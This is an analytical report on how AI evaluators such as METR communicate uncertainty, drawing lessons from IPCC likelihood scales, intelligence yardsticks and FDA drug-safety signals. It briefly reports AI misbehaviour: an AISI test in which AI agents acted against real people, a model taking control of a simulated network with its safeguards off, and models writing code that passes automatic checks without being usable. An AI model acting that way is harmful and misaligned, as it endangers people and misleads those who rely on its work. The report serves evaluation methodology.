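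On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a penalty on steep slopes in its program. Statisticians use such penalties, a technique called regularization, to stop a curve from following random noise, but METR's was too strong and made every curve too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. METR explained in a note later that month that effectively removing the penalty cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

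The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12 after METR corrected a programming mistake. That difference equals about five weeks of progress at the pace METR had measured since 2023, and it is small compared with the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was still right to announce the correction, because the interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and readers shouldn't have to treat a known mistake as part of that uncertainty.

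The public log on the chart's page has a dated entry: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." Anyone who had quoted 14.5 hours could learn from it that the measurements had changed, but needed the separate note to find out which models were affected, in which direction and by how much. Adding "recent 50% horizons fall by up to 20%" to the log would have been enough for most readers.

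Old figures can also keep appearing after a correction, sometimes alongside the new ones. Lee's April article gave the corrected 12 hours for Opus 4.6 but quoted Becker giving "14 and a half". In May, the FAQ on METR's own page still put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, although METR had raised the estimate in January.

### How much the estimate depends on the method

After finding one mistake, METR tested other choices it could reasonably have made. Most of them lowered its estimates of the 50% horizons for the most capable models.

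| Change | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Fit a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 (7 h 11 min), little change for most others |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Allow for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
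| Count failed human attempts (ErnestScribbler) | 28% to 47% higher |

The 40% drop could have meant that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks. Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few public tasks that involve optimising code, which it is generally good at. METR therefore thought the drop mainly showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

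In one experiment, METR changed its data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The curve puts a strong model's success rate on very short tasks close to 100%, so a few careless failures on them flatten the curve, and a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer.

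As METR concluded, most of these alternatives stayed within its published intervals. But its own tests mostly produced lower estimates, so 12 hours may be too high as the middle of the plausible range. ErnestScribbler's result suggests a higher estimate. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but some of the failures probably mean that a task takes longer than METR assumes.

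Nguyen and Fithian found that equal steps on METR's chart aren't equal gains in ability. They estimated how hard each task was for AI models and compared this with how long it took people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

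The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. The choice of tasks matters more, as the January revision showed, and it has a large effect on forecasts. If Opus 4.6's horizon was exactly 12 hours in February 2026 and the trend continues, a 131-day doubling time gives a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work, by mid-2027. With the long-run doubling time of about 196 days, the horizon reaches that length in early 2028. These dates are a scenario and also depend on the starting point. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon covers 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of growth even at the faster rate.

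### What people read into the chart

In January 2026 METR published a list of misreadings of time horizons, written by a lead researcher on the original study. A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, and the most basic misreading is that it measures how long an AI system can work by itself. Models usually finish much faster than a person would. The researcher also explains that a company can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is only worth automating if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't measure such high reliability. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would need about 300 very varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

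The horizon also varies greatly by type of work. METR found that it was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. One estimate of a 2025 model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Even within programming, METR's tasks suit someone new to a project, whereas most professionals know their own code and deal with colleagues and vague instructions.

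The author also admitted to having "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and considered the growth rate the result worth defending. That position is sensible, but METR announces a figure for each new model, and journalists report it. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. But METR says that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can automate, because the remaining failures may take people longer to fix.

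Some critics think the chart hides its uncertainty. Lee pointed out that readers had to hover over the dot for Opus 4.6 to see that its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's staff have stressed the uncertainty themselves. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein wrote on Twitter. His colleague Sydney Von Arx told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph". These warnings answer the charge that METR conceals the uncertainty, but many people see a copy of the chart without reading them, so the warning should also be on the image itself.

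Other critics object to METR's choice of headline result. METR's original study rated tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a tidy test. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argued that this should have been the main result. METR acknowledges on its page that models did worse on messier tasks. The 30% figure is now out of date because it covers only models from early 2025 and before, but the criticism still applies to later versions of the chart.

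In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus called the 50% success level arbitrary. METR replies that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That justifies using either to measure progress, but not using the 50% horizon alone to describe what a model can do, since the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 is about a tenth as long. METR publishes both horizons, and a headline could include both.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own research work. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Other people had made those extrapolations by converting scores on a general index of AI ability into METR's hours, so the gap is better evidence against extending the chart to new models and messier work than against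 METR's measurements.

A time horizon also measures ability, not risk, which METR judges separately, for example in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report.

### The developer study that went out of date

Between February and June 2025, METR also ran a trial to test whether AI makes programmers faster. The participants were experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. They listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

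This surprised many people, because models were improving quickly on tests such as METR's. The way those tests are scored may be part of the explanation. METR found in August 2025 that AI models often wrote code that passed automatic checks but still needed better formatting, quality or test coverage before anyone could use it.

METR began a second study that August with 57 developers, including 10 from the first. METR (2026) published the results in February.

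| Study | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, so the results alone don't show that AI made these developers faster. METR also called the results an unreliable signal, because the developers and tasks in the study were no longer typical. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

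For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. If AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, it saves 25% overall. But if the developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the study measures a saving of only 8%.

METR distinguished likelihood from confidence. It thought it "likely" that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Someone deciding whether to buy AI tools could see that the direction of the change was more reliable than the estimate of its size. METR later surveyed 349 technical workers, who gave median estimates that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of that effect, and its first developer study had already found that developers misjudged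 their own speed.

The first study's title carefully limited its claim to "Early-2025 AI" and "Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity", but in the summer of 2026 METR's research index still summarized the finding in the present tense, as "AI makes them slower". The February update appeared further up the same page, but the older entry didn't mention it. Someone searching for the 19% result could easily have taken it as METR's current view. To prevent this, METR only needed to put the summary in the past tense and add a link to the update. It didn't need to correct or retract the study, which may well have been right about the tools of early 2025.

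## Climate assessments: labels for likelihood and confidence

When METR updated its developer study, it distinguished likelihood from confidence in its own words, whereas climate scientists have fixed labels for both. Every five to seven years, hundreds of scientists review the published evidence for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988. They label their main findings to show how probable an outcome is, how good the evidence is, or both.

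### The two scales

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. To assign a confidence level, a team of authors first grades the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It then grades the agreement as low, medium or high. From these two grades, it chooses one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". No formula converts the grades into a level, so two teams could choose different levels from the same grades. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports only those two grades.

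IARC also grades evidence, but its group names include words such as "probably", which sound like statements of likelihood. The IPCC has a separate scale for likelihood.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

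The ranges overlap. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors should normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and then they don't need to state the confidence. They shouldn't use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

Under the guidance, authors should also claim no more precision than they have. If they know only whether something will rise or fall, they should report the direction with a level of confidence. They should give a range or a probability only if the evidence supports one. METR's statement about developers would therefore give only a direction and a level of confidence, because METR had some evidence of the direction of the change and very little of its size.

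Experts in a group tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. They also require a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how the authors got from the evidence to the label.

### A finding about past temperatures

In 2007 the IPCC judged that the second half of the 20th century was "likely" the warmest 50-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for at least 1,300 years. In its 2013 report, it judged that 1983 to 2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period there in the past 1,400 years, and added "medium confidence" in brackets.

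The 2013 claim names a region, a period and a quantity, so better data could show that it is wrong. "Likely" leaves up to one chance in three that some earlier 30-year period was as warm. "Medium confidence" describes the evidence behind that judgement. Thermometer records of the Northern Hemisphere's climate cover less than two centuries, so for earlier periods scientists use tree rings, ice cores and other natural records, which become scarcer further back in time. New records could therefore change the probability, which someone reading only the 2007 sentence could not have known.

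Even experts who write for the IPCC don't fully separate likelihood from confidence. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) found that these experts gave likelihood terms a wider range of probabilities when the terms were paired with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". Under the guidance, the range should be the same in both cases.

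The meaning of the percentages is also open to dispute, because some statisticians treat a probability as a long-run frequency and others as a degree of belief given the evidence. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) points out that the IPCC uses both kinds of statistics to calculate its likelihoods, and concludes that the IPCC's likelihood terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to one method or another. This matters little to someone deciding how high to build a sea wall, but it is a reason not to treat 66% and 70% as different.

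### An AI finding in the same form

The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy network could have produced these labels:

| Finding | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| With its safeguards off, and starting inside the network, the model takes control of Zero Energy in more than half of its attempts | Virtually certain (99–100%) | It succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. A model that succeeds half the time would do so about once in 4,000 sets of 12 |
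| It could do the same to other hardened company networks with no active defenders | Limited evidence, low agreement | The institute tested one small simulated network, and Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against "fully hardened targets" |
| It could break into Zero Energy from outside | None | The setup error meant that the institute did not test this |

The institute covered all three rows with a single claim about breaking in without human help. With separate labels, a reader can see that only the first is nearly certain. The third row has no label because an evaluator shouldn't call something it hasn't tested "about as likely as not".

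The scales would also have clarified the "highly uncertain" warning in the institute's letter to the prime minister. The institute's directors would have had to choose between "about as likely as not" and "likely (low confidence)". If they could not estimate a probability, they could have written "limited evidence" and said how far other experts agreed.

### How people read the words

Labels like these work only if readers understand them roughly as the authors intended. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested this with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Participants read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind for each. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table,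 and the rest saw a range of numbers printed beside each term.

People generally read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Without printed numbers, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, although the IPCC means less than 10%. The median for "very likely" was 86%, close to the intended 90% or more, but a quarter of participants put it below 70%. Printing the numbers moved the two medians to 17% and 90% and reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%.

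Awkward wording may have contributed to the problem, but it probably wasn't the main cause. The researchers had reworded four sentences to test each term equally often, and some became double negatives, such as one about events that were "very unlikely" to "not continue". Participants still gave similar answers to the different sentences that used the same term.

Budescu and other colleagues then repeated the experiment with almost 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016) summarised the results for the IPCC in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. The table shows how many estimates fell within the IPCC's range.

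| Term | Words, with a link to the IPCC's table | Words with numbers beside them |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Average | 27% | 40% |

Most people took "very likely" in a sentence to mean a probability of around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. The pattern was the same in every country. Printed numbers helped everywhere, and they also made interpretations more similar across languages.

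Even with the numbers in front of them, most people gave answers outside the range. Budescu suggested to SciDev.Net that people's own beliefs about the climate had influenced their estimates. The overlapping ranges may also have confused them, since few people expect "likely" to include 99%.

The IPCC's scale may be harder to understand than it needs to be. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with the terms that American intelligence agencies use, whose ranges don't overlap. The 924 participants, about half of them Australian, read eight statements from intelligence reports and gave the lowest and highest probability that each might mean. Their ranges overlapped with the official range by 66% on average when it appeared in brackets after the term, and by 32% when they saw no numbers. A table that opened with a click, or a note that appeared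 under the cursor, helped much less. Wintle and colleagues noted that participants in Budescu's international study had opened the IPCC's table only about one time in eight.

These experiments probably overstate how much the numbers improve understanding, because a participant who sees "very likely (80–95%)" and is asked what "very likely" means can copy the range. But copying is still better than guessing, and an evaluator can add a range to a sentence with almost no effort.

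Budescu also recommended changing the scale. He and his colleagues worked out new ranges from the way Americans use the terms and applied them to the Australian and British answers. About 40% of those answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. The drawback is that "very likely" in a new report would no longer mean the same as in older ones. Two Indian scientists who had written for the IPCC disagreed about the research when Verma and colleagues asked them. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason for change, because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the existing terms. His argument is weak, since someone who reads "very likely" as 70% doesn't know there is anything to object to. The IPCC kept its scale for its next round of reports.

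### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many officials and scientists fear that people will trust them less if they admit to uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. One version of the unemployment text said that an official report put the number of unemployed people in Britain at 1,484,000. A second version added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third said instead that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

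People rated their trust in the figure on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.52 among those who saw only the figure, 4.31 among those who also saw the range, and 3.51 among those who read a statement that the figure could be higher or lower. The difference between the first two averages could be due to chance. Trust in the writers of the report averaged 4.55 with the figure alone, 4.58 with the range, and 4.19 with the statement.

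The researchers then pooled the first four experiments. A range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had no measurable effect on trust in the source, but the verbal statement lowered it by 0.21. One of these experiments used figures on migration, a subject on which British people disagree strongly. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall, but reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

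The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a live article saw the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 people who answered a short survey, trust in the figure and in the statisticians was about the same for all three versions. Those who saw the range recognised that the figure was more uncertain. The word "estimated" had no clear effect on its own, so an evaluator that relies on it may not convey any uncertainty to readers.

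Unlike the range, the verbal statement also didn't tell people whether the figure might be wrong by 1% or by half, and they may have assumed the worst. The comparison therefore shows that people react badly to uncertainty of unknown size, not that words are always worse than numbers. When an evaluator writes that results "should be interpreted with caution", it too leaves readers without the size of the uncertainty.

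AI evaluators often have to report much wider ranges than unemployment statisticians do. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ran from about 5 hours to 66. One experiment by van der Bles and colleagues used a range closer to this in relative width, reporting a fall in unemployment of 116,000 with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Giving the range this way didn't significantly reduce trust in the figure, but writing it as "±99,000" did. A similar test with migration figures found no significant effect, so the result may depend on small details of presentation.

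Later research during the pandemic produced mostly similar results. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (2021), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested COVID-19 figures on 10,519 people in several countries. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in its source. Statements of uncertainty without numbers could lower both, though the effect varied between countries.

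Telling people that the evidence is poor has a clearer downside. In two experiments in 2021, Claudia Schneider and colleagues showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevents COVID-19. People who read that the quality of the evidence was "low" trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective. In one experiment they were also less willing to use it. People who read nothing about the quality of the evidence responded much as if they had been told it was high.

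Some of that lost trust is justified, because weak evidence deserves less trust. But the loss does harm when people reject an easy precaution that would be worth taking even on weak evidence, such as installing a security update. Leaving out the label would instead lead them to trust the evidence too much. An evaluator can reduce the harm by stating the quality of the evidence and the reason to act anyway in the same passage.

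The IPCC's word "unlikely" may also have side effects. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared it with more positive wording in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 802 British people read an IPCC statement about global warming reaching 3°C and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it.

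| Wording | Average estimate of scientists who agree |
|---|---|
| "Unlikely" to reach 3°C | 42 |
| "A small probability" of reaching 3°C | 59 |
| "A 10–33% probability" of reaching 3°C | 62 |
| "Likely" not to reach 3°C | 40 |

Most people read "unlikely" and "a small probability" as about the same number, but "unlikely" makes them think of reasons why the event won't happen, which can affect their decisions. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a computer game in which players were less willing to leave an area when told a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability". An evaluator warning about a rare but severe failure might therefore do better to use "a 10% chance" than "very unlikely".

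The effect has limits. People were equally concerned about climate change whichever of the four versions of the 3°C statement they read. In another experiment, the wording made less difference when the projection exceeded what people already expected. "Unlikely" is still a good word for a claim that readers should dismiss.

### Fixed words in intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts have the same problem as climate scientists, and their agencies have also assigned numbers to common words for probability. British analysts use a list called the probability yardstick, and American analysts use the terms that Wintle and colleagues tested. The two lists give different numbers for some of the same words.

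| Term | IPCC | British intelligence | American intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 25–35% | 20–45% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–75% | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly likely | 90–100% | 80–90% | 80–95% |

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts attach different probabilities to the same words. An outcome with a 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but not to a climate scientist, and a 5% chance counts as "unlikely" in a climate report but not in an intelligence report. An AI evaluator that uses either field's definitions therefore has to say which ones it is using or give the numbers.

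The NCSC team that assesses threats to the UK belongs to the British government's intelligence assessment profession. It combines classified intelligence with academic, industry and public sources, according to the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the period to 2028. Readers can't check the classified intelligence, so the wording of a judgement matters even more than in a climate report, where they can look up the studies.

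The agency's annual review uses two of the yardstick's terms in one sentence. In the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors" but "highly likely" to make them faster and more efficient. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a 25% to 35% chance that attackers' goals will fundamentally change, though most readers would probably take it as a dismissal. "Highly likely" means an 80% to 90% chance, but the sentence doesn't specify how much faster attackers would become, or by when. If any increase counts, it has probably already happened, since the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November.

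Defining "highly likely" therefore doesn't help much if the event itself is vague. Budescu and colleagues had made the same point about an IPCC statement on a "large abrupt" change in ocean currents. People can disagree about which changes qualify. For AI, a forecast of "at least twice as many confirmed intrusions in 2027 as in 2026" would be easier to check than one of "increased speed, scale and efficiency".

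The yardstick could also have improved the NCSC's "possible – perhaps likely" warning about British company networks. The yardstick doesn't include "possible", and its nearest term is "realistic possibility", which means 40% to just under 50%. If the agency meant a range from that to "likely", it could have written "a 40% to 75% chance". A company director could have used even that wide a range.

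American rules also forbid analysts to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. The IPCC's "likely (medium confidence)" would break that rule. Kause and colleagues' results suggest that the rule is sensible, since one label affected how experts read the other. But newspapers often quote only one sentence, so they can easily leave out a separate one about poor evidence. One solution is to state the probability and the reason for doubt together in plain words, as in "a 55% to 75% chance, based on one test".

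### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent in AI to the IPCC's assessments is a report that governments commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD sit on its advisory panel, according to Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025). Its writers, like the IPCC's, review other people's evidence and don't recommend particular policies.

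The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, and its foreword acknowledges "high uncertainty" about them. The report describes this uncertainty in ordinary prose, without a scale like the IPCC's. For example, Computer Weekly reported that it describes a disagreement between experts who expect new jobs to offset the losses and others who expect large falls in employment and wages. According to a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the report also describes scenarios to 2030 in which AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or speeds up. The summary gives no probabilities for these scenarios.

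In the IPCC's terms, the passage on jobs would be "limited evidence, low agreement". The prose is more useful to someone who wants to know why economists disagree, but a minister comparing twenty findings could use the label to see quickly whether the evidence on cyberattacks is better than the evidence on jobs. The IPCC provides both, with the label in the summary and the explanation in the chapter.

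A harder problem is that the findings age quickly. One key finding of the report, published on 3 February 2026, was that AI agents could "reliably complete some tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour" (quoted in the blog post *AI Safety*, 2026). That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its 80% time horizon at about 70 minutes. If "reliably" means an 80% success rate, the half-hour figure had more than doubled within weeks.

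Bengio and his colleagues had anticipated this. In October 2025 they published the first of two shorter updates, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*'s "First Key Update", because significant changes could occur within months or even weeks. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion piece by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), gives the same reason. The second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).

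The IPCC designed its scales for a subject that changes slowly compared with the evidence. The temperatures of 1983 to 2012 won't change, and each new tree-ring study helps scientists judge whether those temperatures were exceptional. In AI, strong evidence about an old model can be of little use for judging a new one. A label such as "high confidence" doesn't show this limit, so it needs the model's name and the test date beside it.

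Some findings are safer to rely on than others as they get older. "AI agents can complete half-hour tasks" remains true when better models arrive, though it understates what they can do. But "No model can break into a hardened network" becomes false once a model can do so, and it then falsely reassures anyone who still relies on it. A finding that a company's safeguards work can also become false, because attackers keep looking for ways around them. An AI evaluator could attach a confidence level to both kinds of finding, but findings of inability or safety also need a date after which readers should look for a newer test.

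"Agreement" is also harder to judge for AI, because only one or two evaluators may have access to an unreleased model, whereas many independent groups can study the same climate. Most of these evaluators' findings would start as "limited evidence", so the label would do little to help readers distinguish between them. Even so, the evidence grades would suit the International AI Safety Report well, because it compares many studies across different risks. Likelihood terms would suit fewer of its findings, mainly those where repeated tests or a record of past forecasts can support a probability.

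### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's 2007 report contained a serious error that its labels did not prevent. The chapter on Asia said the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. This mixed up the two scales, since "very high" is a level of confidence. The date was a much worse mistake. It came from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article about one glaciologist's prediction.

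According to the next sentence, the glaciers would probably shrink from 500,000 square kilometres to 100,000 by 2035. A 1996 study had given the same two areas, but for all glaciers outside the polar regions and with a date of 2350. Earlier, the same passage had put the area of the Himalayan glaciers at three million hectares, which is 30,000 square kilometres, so a reader who converted the units could have noticed the contradiction.

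Some reviewers questioned the passage before publication, but the authors didn't resolve their comments. In November 2009, an Indian government paper disputed that the glaciers were retreating unusually fast. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, dismissed it as "voodoo science". On 20 January 2010, almost three years after the claim was published, the IPCC conceded that the estimates were poorly substantiated and that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

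The retraction covered one paragraph. The wider finding that glaciers were losing ice in most parts of the world still stood, and the 2035 date had never appeared in the report's summary for policymakers. But critics used the date to attack the whole report, and Pachauri's remark made the IPCC look unwilling to check its claims.

The United Nations and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In August 2010 the council reported that some authors had given high confidence to statements that had little evidence or were too vague to prove wrong. The working groups had also used the scales differently. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), the group on physical science had mostly used likelihood, while the group on impacts, which produced the glacier chapter, had used a combination of likelihood and confidence.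 Mastrandrea and colleagues' guidance, published that November, was partly a response to the council's criticisms.

In 2011 the IPCC also adopted a formal procedure for correcting errors. People can report a suspected mistake to its secretariat. The leaders of the relevant working group then examine it, usually with the chapter's authors, and the IPCC publishes any correction on its website. The procedure covers only mistakes the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. New evidence and differences of scientific opinion are left for the next report.

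METR's changes in early 2026 fit this division well. The faulty penalty in its program was an error by the IPCC's definition, while the new set of tasks was not. But an AI evaluator can't hold new evidence for a report several years away, so it would also need a quick way to mark findings that were correct when published but are now out of date, such as METR's result that AI slowed developers down by 19%.

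## Warnings issued while an inquiry is open: drug signals and an AI test incident

The IPCC's correction procedure covers mistakes in finished assessments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a routine for an earlier stage, when it suspects a drug is causing harm but hasn't finished investigating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had no comparable routine in July 2026, when it discovered that AI agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. It published a first account within a week and two more by late October.

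### The FDA's list of possible harms

Even a large trial can miss a side effect that affects one patient in 20,000, so rare harms often emerge only after a drug goes on sale. The FDA looks for them in what it now calls the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a database of reports from manufacturers, health professionals and patients. A 2007 law requires the agency to tell the public every quarter about any "potential signals of serious risks" it finds there. The first list, in September 2008, named 20 drugs, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

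Managed Healthcare Executive explained that a drug can get onto the list because the reported events are severe or because there are many of them. Neither shows how often the drug causes harm. The database doesn't record how many people took the drug without trouble, many doctors never send in a report, and news coverage of a suspected side effect can prompt many more reports.

The FDA's *Potential Signals of Serious Risks/New Safety Information* lists drugs for which the agency has identified a potential safety issue. The FDA says a listing does not mean it has concluded that the drug has the risk, and it tells doctors and patients that a listing is no reason to stop prescribing or taking the drug.

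Each entry gives the drug, the possible harm and the status of the FDA's review. At first, the status is usually that the agency is evaluating the need for regulatory action. When the review ends, the FDA replaces this with the outcome, such as a new warning on the label or a decision that no action is necessary "at this time". For example, the first list included cancers in children and young adults who took TNF blockers, a class of drugs for arthritis and bowel disease. In August 2009 the FDA ordered a stronger warning about this risk.

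Dhodapkar and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2022) examined 603 signals that the FDA had listed from 2008 to 2019. Most led to some action, usually a label change. But in a sample of the signals, published studies supported only about a third of the FDA's actions. A listing is therefore more likely to be followed by a new warning than by proof of harm.

The list has two weaknesses. First, the FDA sets no deadline for finishing a review, so a drug can stay under suspicion for years. Second, a finding of "no action at this time" only weakly clears a drug, much like IARC's Group 3, and it appears on a web page for a past quarter that few patients will revisit.

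### Varenicline: seven years with the strongest warning

Pfizer began selling varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, in the United States as Chantix in 2006. In November 2007 the FDA published an "early communication about an ongoing safety review" of reports that patients had become suicidal or behaved erratically. In July 2009 it ordered a boxed warning, the strongest kind. Psychiatric News' *Industry Briefs* attributes the decision to reports of suicidal thoughts and of aggressive and erratic behaviour.

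By then the FDA had received 98 reports of suicide among people taking varenicline. That sounds damning, but some users of any popular drug will kill themselves for unrelated reasons. Suppose five million Americans had each taken varenicline for 12 weeks. At the national suicide rate of the time, about 11 per 100,000 people a year, the expected number of suicides would be

5,000,000 × 12/52 × 11/100,000 ≈ 127,

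even if the drug had no effect. The 98 reports can't rule out a real effect either, because nobody knows how many suicides went unreported.

Nicotine withdrawal can also cause depression and agitation, which made it even harder to tell whether varenicline was responsible. But some patients developed symptoms while they were still smoking, and many recovered when they stopped taking the drug. These cases justified an FDA warning that varenicline might be the cause. The FDA also required Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which made the rival drug bupropion, to run a trial that could settle the question.

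The EAGLES trial, published in *The Lancet* (Anthenelli et al., 2016), randomly assigned 8,144 smokers in 16 countries to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. About half had a current or past psychiatric disorder. Neither participants nor researchers knew who was taking which treatment. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, with another 12 weeks of follow-up. The main safety measure was the share of participants who had a moderate or severe psychiatric event, such as depression, aggression or suicidal behaviour.

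| Outcome | Varenicline | Bupropion | Patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric event, no psychiatric history | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Psychiatric event, with psychiatric history | 6.5% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Did not smoke in weeks 9 to 24, everyone | 21.8% | 16.2% | 15.7% | 9.4% |

Among people without a psychiatric history, varenicline users had fewer events than placebo users. Among people with a psychiatric history, the event rate was 1.6 percentage points higher on varenicline than on placebo, with a 95% interval from 0.4 points lower to 3.6 points higher. The trial was therefore strong evidence against a large effect, but it did not rule out a small increase in people with psychiatric disorders.

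The trial was also too small to provide much information about suicide itself. The only participant who died by suicide was taking the placebo. When an event happens to none of n people, the upper 95% limit on its rate is roughly 3/n. About 2,000 people took varenicline, so the trial could not rule out a suicide rate as high as about one in 670 among them.

In September 2016 Pfizer and the FDA's reviewers gave a panel of advisers different interpretations of the data. Ten of the 19 voting members wanted to remove the boxed warning, four to modify it and five to keep it, The Hospitalist reported. The FDA removed the boxed warning that December. FDA (2016) described the risk as "lower than previously suspected" but still present, especially for people in treatment for mental illness. The agency revised its warning and kept a less prominent version on the label.

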